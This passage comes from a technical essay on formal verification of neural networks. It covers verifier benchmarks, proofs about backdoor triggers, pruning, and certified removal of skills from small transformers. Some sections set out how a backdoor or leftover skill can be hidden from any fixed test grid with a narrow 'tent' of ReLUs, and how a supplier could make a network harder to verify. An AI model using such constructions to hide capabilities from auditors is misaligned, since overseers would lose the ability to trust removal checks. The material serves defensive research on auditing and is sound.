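Setting $a = 1$ forces $h_1 = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $h_1 = 0$. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers come from software verification. They set some ReLUs to on or off, use a linear arithmetic routine to check whether these choices contradict one another, and record each contradiction so they can skip other cases that contain it. In the worst case, the number of cases for both kinds of solver still doubles with every ReLU.

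Branch and bound limits the doubling by computing bounds before each split. If the bounds prove the claim, the verifier stops. Otherwise it picks a ReLU, splits the problem in two, computes new bounds for each half, and discards any half where they prove the claim. It repeats this on the remaining parts until none are left or it finds a real counterexample. A ReLU whose input range lies entirely on one side of zero never needs a split, so tighter bounds mean fewer cases.

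Linear formulas give tighter bounds than intervals. When $z$ lies between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the straight line $(z+1)/2$. For the example network this gives

$$y \ \le\ \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} \ =\ 1.$$

The inputs cancel, so the claim that intervals could not prove now needs no split. The CROWN family of methods works this way, as did the most precise of Urban's analyses. Program analysts use the term abstract interpretation for the general approach of computing with descriptions of whole sets instead of single values. The method also needs lines below the ReLU. Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid, but the slope can affect the limit. If the output were $h_1 - h_2$, a slope of 1 in the lower line for $h_2$ would give an upper limit of 2, and a slope of 0 would give 1.

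### Collision avoidance

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network's five inputs are the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and both aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs score the possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

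In 2017 Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with Reluplex, an SMT solver that extends the simplex method to ReLUs. Reluplex splits a ReLU into cases only after repeated attempts to satisfy it have failed. Under one property, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. "Directly ahead" means a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and an angle within 0.06 radians of the nose. Another property requires a strong right turn when the intruder is close and approaching from the left, which rules out advising a turn towards it. These are proofs of absence because they cover every encounter in the stated ranges.

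The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report faster checks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers gave each of the 186 combinations of property and network 116 seconds, and three tools settled all of them. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 46. Newer hardware accounts for some of the speedup, but there are still $2^{300}$ possible ReLU patterns, so the tools must be ruling out most of them in large groups. The property holds in 139 cases and is false in the other 47, for which the tools return an encounter that violates it.

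### Larger networks

The competition has grown quickly. Eight teams took part in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) recorded in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eleven teams submitted entries in 2026, and the report lists 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, tunes the lower slopes automatically and splits where the bounds are still too loose. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, and 1,982 of those verdicts were that the forbidden output never occurs. These are its results on some of the benchmarks:

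| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
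| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The people who proposed some of the benchmarks removed the easy cases, so the rates don't represent typical queries. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it. Each of those claims concerns small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel, and a small change leaves most ReLUs in the same state. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundred times smaller, but no tool proved any claim about them. Their neurons replace numbers with plus or minus one, so a tiny change in an input can flip a value from one to the other.

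Two networks with the same behaviour can also differ in how hard they are to verify. For one benchmark, the program ReluSplitter rewrote networks so that they computed the same function but had more ReLUs that could be either active or inactive across the inputs being checked. The two leading tools settled all 120 of those queries, but several weaker ones did worse. An untrusted supplier could use the same method on a larger scale to make a network harder to verify.

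Language models are transformers, so the two networks in the last row of the table are the closest to them in architecture. These networks have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they classify small pictures with about 60 per cent accuracy. Their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one to make verification easier. For each query, a tool must determine whether the label can change if every pixel value moves by at most 1/255 of its range. With 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN confirmed that 123 of 200 labels could not change. Another tool, ACT, returned "holds" for all 200. This perfect score is weak evidence until someone confirms it, because no other tool confirmed more than 123, ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and the benchmark leaves out nearly all images with known counterexamples, so it could hardly expose a false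 "holds".

Developers now publish the weights of language models with 500 billion parameters, more than six million times as many as these transformers have. A proof about such a model would also have to cover a larger set of inputs, because "any prompt about virology" includes far more inputs than tiny changes to one picture.

For the sentence classifiers in the table, a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verified network, which has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, sorts those lists into two classes. One of the tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. For each query, the verifier checks whether every point in the box gets the right label. A proof does not cover the language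 model, and the box may miss a rewording that nobody generated. The box can also contain points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 refutations may not matter in practice.

### Trusting the verifier

Verifiers are complicated software and can have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and eight of the 13 tools were penalized. Agate, an early-stage tool, had 955 penalties because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The penalties cover invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they overstate how often a tool certified something untrue.

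False proofs are the more worrying kind of error, because the organisers only discover a wrong "holds" if another tool produces a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this. The first turns 100 random logical formulas, half satisfiable and half contradictory, into networks much like the two-clause network in the hardness proof. Four tools got all 100 right, so the family that makes verification hard in theory is still manageable with at most 100 variables per formula. The second benchmark hides counterexamples where the standard search methods tend to miss them. α,β-CROWN lost points on one of the benchmark's 60 queries, and NeuralSAT on eight.

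Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step, so a property that holds by a small margin in exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no penalties. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool that uses a language model to write code. This could be good news about the tool, or a reason to want stronger evidence than a clean record, namely a written proof that a small, separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, but a proof may have to list an enormous number of cases.

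### Backdoors and missing pathways

To rule out a backdoor, a verifier has to consider how a single trigger affects many images. One procedure for image classifiers does this by combining proof with sampling. The user chooses a patch size, a target label and a success rate, such as 90 per cent. The procedure then checks whether any patch of that size, stamped in one fixed place, would make the classifier assign the target label to at least 90 per cent of images.

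The proof part takes a few random images at a time, say five. For each possible position, it treats the patch's pixels as unknowns that are the same in all five images. Bound propagation then gives linear conditions that the patch must meet to fool the network on each image. If the five sets of conditions contradict one another at every position, no patch can fool the network on all five images.

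A trigger that works on 90 per cent of images would work on all five images in a random set with probability $0.9^5$, or about 59 per cent, so at most 41 per cent of random sets could be free of a shared trigger. If the proof part shows that well over 41 per cent of the sampled sets have no shared trigger, then no such trigger exists, apart from a small chance of statistical error. For a classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of ten neurons, and with error rates set at 1 per cent, this took 95 random sets for the label 0 and 188 for the label 2.

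Each set needs more than one image, because some patch will nearly always succeed on a single image and the result would be uninformative, but with thousands of images the proof step runs out of time. The guarantee doesn't rule out every backdoor. A trigger that works on 80 per cent of images would pass, and so could one whose pattern varies with the picture. The procedure also found fairly effective triggers in some networks that nobody had tampered with, and these matter to an auditor almost as much as planted ones.

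A global specification covers the whole input domain, whereas most of the competition's image queries cover inputs near one known picture. It can state that one input feature has no influence on a decision. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, work through dependency fairness, which requires that changing only a sensitive attribute never changes the label. They turn the side-by-side check for non-interference into one larger network. A small hand-made network feeds copies of the classifier one version of an applicant for each value of the attribute, and a second one outputs a number that is negative exactly when the labels disagree. An ordinary verifier can then check that this number is never negative.

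This is non-interference applied to labels. The attribute may still change the scores, as long as the label stays the same. Its effects along two routes through the network might also cancel out, so the proof doesn't show that the components are unconnected. Boetius and Leue themselves call the criterion overly simplistic, because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the attribute from the network, which is known not to be enough for fairness. Other inputs, such as a postcode, may carry much the same information.

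Wurm's objection to exact non-interference applies here too, since a slight shift in the score may flip the label for some applicant close to the boundary between yes and no. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) therefore count a flip only if the network was confident in one of the two answers. They added this check to an existing verifier, Marabou, and searched for the lowest confidence level at which the property holds. The result might be that religion never changes a decision made with more than 80 per cent confidence. This is a weaker claim than the absence of a pathway, but a trained network has some chance of meeting it.

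Verifiers can prove some global claims about realistic networks. One benchmark in the competition uses small networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, and it includes claims that a larger input never gives a smaller estimate. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 claims in this benchmark, but four tools refuted all 50 monotonicity claims about ACAS Xu networks.

A network's architecture can make such proofs much easier. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest set of features that, when fixed, provably guarantees a prediction while the other features vary within a given distance. If a network scores every feature separately and adds up the scores, the number of verifier runs needed grows only in proportion to the number of features. Once features can interact, even in small groups, the general problem is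 as hard as it is for ordinary networks. The additive design loses accuracy, however, because many predictions depend on how features combine.

### Writing down the forbidden behaviour

The condition for "advises a turn towards the intruder" is easy to write, because the intruder's position is among the network's inputs and the turn is its output. Nothing in a language model's inputs or outputs measures whether a text helps someone make a weapon. A paragraph on sterile technique might be useless to one reader, routine for a nurse, and the missing step for someone trying to make a weapon. How dangerous it is depends on what the reader already knows and what other answers they have collected.

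In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) write, "Verification presupposes a specification." Fact-checking ought to be easier to specify than whether an answer gives real help to a weapon-maker, because professional fact-checkers follow a documented nine-stage routine and publish their standards. There is no comparable routine for judging such answers. Yet among 121 works, the survey found none that formally specifies how to put a claim into checkable form or how to correct a published verdict.

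To get around this, a developer could train a second network, a classifier, to score texts for danger, attach it to the language model in the way Boetius and Leue attach their checking network, and try to prove that the score never exceeds some threshold. Their checking network is exact because they built it by hand, but a trained classifier makes mistakes. The proof would establish only that the model never writes anything the classifier flags, so it would not rule out dangerous texts that the classifier misses.

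Verifiers already accept this kind of substitution for inputs. In one competition benchmark, a generative network produces slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the claim to check is that a classifier labels all of them correctly. Six tools settled all 72 queries, and the claim held in 64. The proofs cover only the images the generator can produce, which may leave out some of the slanted digits that people write.

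### Proof as a safety strategy

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a programme for basing the safety of advanced AI on proofs. A guarantee in this programme has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. The proof doesn't have to cover all the weights of a huge network. A powerful model could propose a plan or a small controller, and a simple checker could reject anything without a valid proof.

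Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so what it shows about the world depends entirely on the model that connects the two. He argued that no adequate model exists for the threats people fear most. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting what it does inside a human body. Even with a perfect set of rules, one would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can make. He also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles before the dangerous systems arrive.

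In one benchmark, a network steers a simulated quadrotor, and the claim to be proved is that the controller is stable, meaning roughly that it returns the aircraft to a steady state after a disturbance. The two leading tools settled all 80 queries and proved 68 of them. The benchmark is a small example of the guaranteed-safety programme, with a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model, however, is a small network trained to approximate the physics. If it predicts the aircraft's motion incorrectly, the aircraft may crash even though the proof is valid. Engineers can reduce that risk by comparing the model with test flights, but no similar comparison is available for the effect of an AI system's advice on a society.

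Proponents can answer that a specification may be cautious instead of accurate, as a compiler's analysis is. A DNA synthesis company doesn't need to predict what every sequence does if its machines refuse everything that isn't on an approved list. Such a rule also blocks harmless new sequences, and much of the disagreement is over how much of that people would accept. For the company with the virology model, the equivalent would be a fixed list of permitted answers. A few lines of ordinary code could enforce the list, and a programmer could verify them completely. But the proof would cover only the filter, and anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without it.

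## Removing components and proving what the removal did

Unlike adding a fixed filter, removing a capability from the model itself requires changing its weights. The simplest change is ablation, which sets a component's weights or output to zero or another fixed value. Researchers first used verifiers to prove that an ablation leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, as when a compiler deletes dead code. They have only recently tried to prove that an ablation removes a behaviour.

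### Neurons that are always zero

A dead neuron outputs zero on every allowed input, so deleting it doesn't change the network's output on those inputs. *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues, 2019) presents NNSimplify, a tool that finds and deletes dead neurons. In the paper's example, a tiny network has two neurons, $v_2$ and $v_3$, that always have the same value, and a third that computes $v_4 = v_2 - v_3$. A solver can prove that $v_4$ is always zero, so it can be deleted. $v_2$ and $v_3$ then feed into nothing, so they can be deleted too. Engineers usually shrink networks by deleting the connections with the smallest weights, but that method would delete nothing here because all the weights have the same size.

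Solver queries are slow, so NNSimplify first runs the network on random inputs and rules out removing any neuron that is non-zero on at least one of them. For each remaining neuron, it uses the verifier Marabou to check whether any input can activate it. The query leaves out the later layers because they can't affect the neuron's value. NNSimplify then deletes the neurons that Marabou has proved are always zero.

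Gokulanathan and colleagues applied this to the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have a total of 13,500 hidden neurons. In tests with 20,000 random inputs per network, 1,069 neurons were never active. With a limit of four hours per query, Marabou proved that 535 of these were dead, found inputs that activate 15, and timed out on the other 519. The tool could therefore delete about 4 per cent of all the hidden neurons, and at most 29 of the 300 in any one network.

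The 15 live neurons had each been inactive on 20,000 random inputs, so an engineer who relied on testing would have deleted them and changed the network's behaviour on some inputs. That test gives 95 per cent confidence only that a neuron is active on less than about 0.015 per cent of inputs. Of the 550 candidates that Marabou settled, nearly 3 per cent were live, in networks with only five input variables. The 519 unsettled neurons could be dead or live, so the tool keeps them.

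The proofs show only that the output of a neuron counted as dead stays below 0.01, not that it is always zero, because Marabou could not express "not zero". A neuron that peaked at 0.009 would have passed as dead. Changing this threshold made almost no difference to which neurons the tool deleted, which suggests that the neurons it tested were either truly dead or clearly active.

### Other components that a network can do without

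Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, extended the method to neurons that are active but unnecessary. They call a ReLU phase-redundant if it is always on or always off. A ReLU that is always on passes its input through unchanged, so the next layer can take over the neuron's computation. If a neuron computes $2x + 3$, which is positive for every allowed $x$, and the next neuron multiplies the result by 5, the next neuron can compute $10x + 15$ directly. Deleting an always-on neuron therefore makes the network smaller but keeps everything the neuron computed.

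A neuron is forward-redundant if it affects later neurons but its effects cancel out further on. Suppose $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, two neurons in the next layer compute $y + 1$ and $y + 2$, and the output is the second minus the first. The output is always 1. Replacing $y$ with zero changes both neurons whenever $x$ is positive, but never changes the output.

For a classifier, it may be enough that the removal leaves the winning label unchanged. Lahav and Katz call this result-preserving redundancy. In their example, a single-input network chooses label 1 whenever the input is above 0.1. One neuron switches on only above 0.2 and can only increase label 1's lead. At an input of 0.5, label 1 leads 1.3 to 0.3 with this neuron and 1.0 to 0.6 without it, so removing the neuron makes the network less confident but doesn't change its answer.

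Finally, a user may accept a small error. If a ReLU's input ranges from $l$ (below zero) to $u$ (above zero), the best straight-line replacement is wrong by at most

$$\frac{-l\,u}{2(u-l)}.$$

Replacing a ReLU with its best linear approximation causes an error of up to 0.25 if its input ranges from −1 to 1, but only about 0.005 if the range is −0.01 to 1. A ReLU that is almost always on can therefore be replaced with little error, and Lahav and Katz call such neurons relaxed-redundant. However, the errors build up through the layers. When they allowed an error of 0.01 per neuron on the ACAS Xu networks, the guaranteed limit on the output error was 525, which is too large to be useful, although they say the true error is probably far smaller.

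Over the whole range of inputs, Lahav and Katz's method removed only 4.2 per cent of neurons without any error and 4.9 per cent with the loosest tolerance, although they report reducing network size by up to 71 per cent within a tolerance. In their experiments, the reductions were large only after they divided the input space into 32,768 boxes and simplified a separate copy of the network for each box. In a random sample of 50 boxes, they removed 82.5 per cent of neurons on average without changing any label. For some boxes they removed every neuron, leaving a single linear formula, but for another they removed only 58 per cent.

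On average, about 70 per cent of neurons were phase-redundant in a sampled box, compared with about 4 per cent over the whole input space. Most of the neurons that do nothing in one box must therefore do something in another, so a component's idleness on one kind of input is poor evidence that the network can do without it.

The same effect makes verification faster. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, simplify a network for the small region around one image before they run a verifier. This reduced the number of ReLUs by a factor of 10.6 on average, and took the largest network they tested from 286,820 ReLUs to about 7,200 in a few seconds. The reduced network gives exactly the same outputs as the original within that region, so a proof about either network there also holds for the other, but it may behave quite differently elsewhere.

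### Pruning without a proof

Ordinary pruning deletes small weights and then retrains the network to recover its accuracy. It removes far more than NNSimplify does, but it gives no guarantee about how the network's outputs will change. Deleting a weight of 0.001 can change the output by 5 if the next layer multiplies that weight's contribution by 5,000. A pruned network can match the original's accuracy on a test set and still give very different answers on other inputs.

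After pruning, a verifier can check whether the new network still behaves like the original. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, study two standards. One requires the outputs of the two networks to stay within some $\varepsilon$ of each other on every input in a region, and the other requires the networks to choose the same label. Checking either is co-NP-complete, but when the two networks have similar weights, it helps to track the difference between their outputs directly. Suppose the original computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the pruned version computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.99x)$, and $x$ lies between 0 and 1. Bounding each output separately gives 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.99, so the outputs could seem to differ by as much as 1. Tracking the difference gives $0.01x$, which never exceeds 0.01.

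On pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN, this shortcut made the checks more than 300 times faster than α,β-CROWN in the median case. It didn't help prove that the labels always match, so Teuber and colleagues proposed a weaker standard that takes the classifier's confidence into account.

These proofs are useful for saving memory, but they are evidence against any claim that the network has lost a capability. If the smaller network gives the same output on every allowed input, it still has every behaviour of the original on those inputs, including any backdoor. If the company with the virology model proved that the part it deleted was dead, it would also prove that the edited model answers every virology question exactly as before. To show that a capability is gone, the company needs to remove a part that affects the outputs and prove how the outputs change.

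### Proving that a skill is gone

Researchers had already proved that specific edits to a network's weights correct its outputs on whole regions of inputs. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) defined a patch as a change to the weights that brings the output for every input in a given region into a permitted set. It noted that ordinary retraining can't guarantee this, even with zero training error, because training uses finitely many examples and the region contains infinitely many inputs.

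*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) showed how to edit a piecewise-linear network so that its outputs provably stay in a permitted set across a whole region of inputs. Such a network divides the region into pieces and applies one linear formula on each piece. If the permitted set is convex with flat sides and contains the outputs at a piece's corners, it also contains all the outputs in between, so the method only has to constrain a finite list of corners. Editing the weights would normally move the pieces. To avoid this, the method uses one copy of the weights to determine which ReLUs are on and edits only a second copy, which computes the values.

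Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, a preprint from October, apply proofs to the edits that interpretability researchers make. They want to show that disabling a particular component removes one skill, A, and preserves another, B. Their simplest network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and one output for each skill. A skill "fires" when its output is positive, and skill B, for example, should fire when the input $x_1$ is above 0.5. Their definitions are as follows:

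- An edit is any change to the weights that keeps the network's shape. It may ablate neurons, delete the connection from a neuron to one output, or add a constant to neurons' inputs, which they call steering.
- Removal of A over a region means that output A was positive everywhere in the region before the edit, and is zero or negative everywhere in it afterwards.
- Preservation of B means that output B is still positive throughout one stated region and still zero or negative throughout another.
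- The certified radius is the distance by which all sides of the region can move outwards before the claim fails.

For example, one of the claims about B covers all inputs with $x_1$ at least 0.6. Its certified radius is 0.0996, so the claim holds down to about 0.5004, almost exactly where B should stop firing. The radius was the same before the edit, so removing A did not weaken this claim about B.

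An SMT solver proves the claims for all but the largest network, and repeating the proof for larger and smaller regions gives the radius. Uddin and colleagues obtained these results:

| Network | Method | Removal radius | Preservation radius after the edit | Preservation radius before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 16 hidden neurons | exact | at least 0.6 | 0.0996 | 0.0996 |
| Three inputs, two hidden layers | exact | at least 0.5 | 0.0742 | 0.0938 |
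| Simplified transformer, 8 wide, 2 heads | exact | 0.0156 | 0.0125 | 0.0344 |
| Standard transformer, 64 wide, 4 heads, 2 layers | bounds | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 | not given |

For the transformers, the radius measures noise added to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The simplified transformer replaces the usual attention formula with threshold gates that the exact solver can handle. In a single query, the solver lets each position hold any mixture of the possible tokens. These mixtures include every real token sequence, so a proof about all of them covers the real ones.

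In this model, skill A depended on an attention head and three ordinary neurons together. Switching off only the attention heads, or only the ordinary neurons, left A working. Switching off the whole group removed A but also damaged B, whose radius fell by nearly two thirds.

The exact method quickly becomes too slow as the model gets wider. For a version with one head and six tokens, a query with noise took 230 seconds at a width of 8 and exceeded the 300-second limit at a width of 12. Uddin and colleagues therefore switched to bound propagation with CROWN for the standard transformer. The edit reduced accuracy on A to chance and left accuracy on B at 100 per cent.

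The result for the standard transformer is weaker than the table suggests. The search found no separate group of heads and neurons responsible for A, so the edit instead blocks attention at particular positions in the text, and the proof covers only that intervention. The proven radius of 0.0091 is also only a lower limit. An attack violated the removal claim at a radius of 0.03, and nobody knows whether the claim holds between the two.

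A larger problem is that the proof covers tiny disturbances to a prompt's embeddings, whereas a user changes words. Replacing one token with another moves the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius, so the proof for one prompt need not apply to the same prompt with one token changed. Uddin and colleagues claim to cover every possible prompt only in the exact cases, which use the smallest models.

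The skills are also much easier to specify than a dangerous capability. One is to recognise when a text has more opening than closing quotation marks, and another is to add numbers and keep the remainder after division. A short program can decide whether an output shows either skill, but Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that no such program exists for real harms.

### A removed skill that still affects the output

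An output can stay below zero and still depend on the input that used to trigger the skill. To measure this dependence, Uddin and colleagues adapt the two-copy check for non-interference, using inputs that differ only in one forbidden feature. They find the largest possible difference between the two outputs for skill A and call it the certified influence, where a value of zero means exact non-interference.

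In a two-input network with well-separated skills, ablation reduced the forbidden input's influence on output A from 22 to less than 0.001. In another, whose skills were deliberately made to share neurons, the edit passed as a removal, and output A no longer became positive anywhere in the region. But changing the forbidden input could still move output A by as much as 10, down from 63 before the edit.

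The claim of removal is true whether the forbidden feature has no influence on the output or just too little to make the skill fire, but the skill may come back much more easily in the second case. Suppose output A is −11 without the forbidden feature and −1 with it. The skill never fires, but adding 6 to a single bias changes these values to −5 and 5, and the skill returns. When the influence is zero, no change to that bias can make the output depend on the forbidden feature. Influence is therefore the better measure for anyone worried about later changes to the weights, although a proof about influence still covers only the current weights. Uddin and colleagues certified an influence of exactly zero for a transformer, over a larger radius than the removal claim.

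Steering was less reliable than ablation. It subtracts a fixed amount, the dose, from the neurons' inputs, and a stronger dose can restore a skill that a weaker one removed. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* gives an example with three neurons whose values are always 1, 2 and 3. Output A multiplies them by 4, −4 and 2, adds the results and subtracts 1, which gives 1, so the skill fires. A dose of 1 changes the values to 0, 1 and 2 and the output to −1, which removes the skill. A dose of 2 changes the values to 0, 0 and 1, and the output returns to 1 because the second neuron, which had been lowering it, is now silent.

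People often choose a steering direction by comparing average activity on inputs with and without the skill. On the two-input network with separate skills, steering this way reduced B's certified radius from 0.0996 to 0.0656 at a dose of 16, and larger doses eventually broke B. On a transformer, no dose removed A while preserving B.

### Why no fixed set of tests can certify a removal

Uddin and colleagues prove that, for networks with continuous inputs, no finite set of tests chosen by a fixed rule can replace a solver if the tests examine only the edited network's outputs. For any such set, they can build an edited network that passes every test and still has the skill.

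The construction needs only three ReLUs. Suppose the tester checks $x = 0, 0.1, 0.2$ and so on up to 1. We hide the skill between 0.5 and 0.6 by using the function

$$t(x) = 25\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.51) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.55) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.59)\big].$$

Its graph looks like a tent. It is zero up to 0.51, rises to 1 at 0.55, falls back to zero at 0.59 and stays there, because the three slopes of 25, −50 and 25 cancel. The original network computes skill A through a strong main pathway, adds $t(x)$ and subtracts 0.5. When someone ablates the main pathway, the output is $t(x) - 0.5$:

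| $x$ | $t(x)$ | output after the edit | tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | yes |
| 0.52 | 0.25 | −0.25 | no |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | −0.25 | no |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.5 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | yes |

The skill still fires between 0.53 and 0.57, but all eleven tests fall outside that range and give −0.5, so it appears to be gone. A narrower and steeper tent would escape a finer grid in the same way. Skill B can have its own pathway that the edit never touches, so even a formal proof that B survives would not reveal that the first skill still fires.

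Choosing each test based on earlier outputs doesn't help if the tester follows a fixed rule. Suppose we run the tester on a network that truly lacks the skill and record which inputs it tries. We then add a tent function that is zero at those inputs but rises between them, high enough to lift the network's output above zero. The tester will try the same inputs, get the same outputs and reach the same verdict. Any such tester that approves a genuine removal will therefore also approve a false one.

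Uddin and colleagues built a network of this kind that passed 40,401 tests on a grid and 300 random ones. The network still had the skill in a band 0.0006 wide, which the tests missed because the band lay between grid points 0.002 apart and no random test landed in it. The solver found the band.

They also looked for cases that nobody had planted. Among 160 trained networks with four or five inputs, they found three in which an edit passed a full grid, 1,000 random tests and the checks on skill B, but the solver still found an input on which A fired. Two million random inputs hit none of the surviving regions, so each region occupies less than about 1.5 millionths of the input space, with 95 per cent confidence. The same search found no cases in 160 networks with two or three inputs. The problem can therefore occur without a dishonest developer, though these three cases don't show how common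 it is in large models.

The theorem doesn't cover testers that choose inputs at random, because the person hiding the skill can't know which inputs to avoid. In the example above, the skill still fires on 4 per cent of the range, so 100 random tests would all miss it with probability $0.96^{100}$, about 1.7 per cent. But random tests only limit how large a surviving region is likely to be. If a skill survives on one input in a million, a million random tests still miss it about 37 per cent of the time, and an attacker who searches for such inputs may find one sooner than random testing would.

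The theorem also doesn't cover methods that read the weights, and these methods can turn a finite set of tests into a proof. In the example, every point is within 0.05 of a test, and every test gives −0.5. If we knew from the weights that the output never changes faster than 10 per unit of $x$, it could rise by at most 0.5 from the nearest test, so it could never exceed zero. The tent's slope is 25, and a tester who sees only the outputs can't rule out a slope that steep.

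Even with a limit on prompt length, a language model has far too many possible prompts to test them all, so a skill could survive on prompts that nobody tried. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports a related failure in an audit that ran models edited to forget certain data but never retrained them. In a quarter of the settings, the audit missed an attack that suppressed the answers by a fixed amount. In most settings, the reference model, retrained without the data, also failed to meet the audit's original pass mark.

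### Proving that a circuit matches the whole network

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses solvers to certify circuits, the subsets of components that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. It fixes all components outside the circuit at constant values, then checks that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's output for every input in a region. As in the test for influence, the solver compares two copies on the same input, in this case the circuit and the full network.

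The usual way to find a circuit is to delete components one at a time and keep each deletion if the output barely changes on sample inputs. On four small image networks, circuits found this way often failed when the images changed slightly. Between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent of them matched the full network across the whole range of small changes. When the search kept only deletions that a verifier could certify over that range, every circuit matched, because the certification guaranteed it. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, with about 16 neurons instead of 13 for handwritten digits, but each took around ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

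Such a proof shows that the circuit is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour. It doesn't show that the rest of the network can't produce the same behaviour, which is what someone who wants to remove it needs to know. The paper's own toy example makes the difference clear. A network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2, \qquad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \qquad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad v_6 = 0.$$

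The symbol $\oplus$ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of its terms are 1. The network's output is $v_1 \oplus v_2 \oplus \dots \oplus v_6$. Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the output is always $x_2$. The component $v_1$ is a perfect circuit, because it gives the right answer on its own for every input.

If we ablate $v_1$, the remaining terms cancel and the output is always 0. Checking all four possible inputs proves that the network no longer outputs $x_2$. But ablating $v_3$ and $v_5$ as well restores the behaviour, because the output becomes $v_2 \oplus v_4 = x_1 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_2 = x_2$.

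To prevent this, we have to ablate $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ together. The remaining components can then produce only 0 or $x_1 \oplus x_2$, no matter which others we delete. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* calls such a group a blocking set, because no circuit can match the full network without using at least one component from it. A network with six components has only 64 subsets to check, but the number doubles with every component added, and the paper's experiments were limited to blocking sets of up to three components. A proof that a set is blocking covers only further deletions, whereas fine-tuning can change every remaining weight.

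## Whether interpretability can divide a network into parts that can be checked

Trying every combination of components is feasible only for very small networks. Programmers avoid this problem in large programs by checking one function at a time and then showing that the functions fit together. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, might allow the same approach if researchers could find parts of a network that play the role of functions.

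To verify a network by checking its parts, we need a list of parts that covers everything it computes, an account of what each part can do, and a way to work out what they do together. The list can be incomplete if we can prove a limit on what the rest of the network contributes. Suppose a network shows a forbidden behaviour only when a certain score is positive, and the parts we understand can never bring that score above −2. If the rest can add at most 1.5, the behaviour is impossible. If the rest could add 3, we haven't ruled out the behaviour, even if it adds only 0.1 on every input anyone has tried.

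Researchers can't yet produce such a list for a language model. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that large models have millions of neurons and that the field has no accepted method for choosing which to study. So nobody can guarantee that they have studied the neurons that matter, or even estimate the probability that they have.

### Features that share neurons

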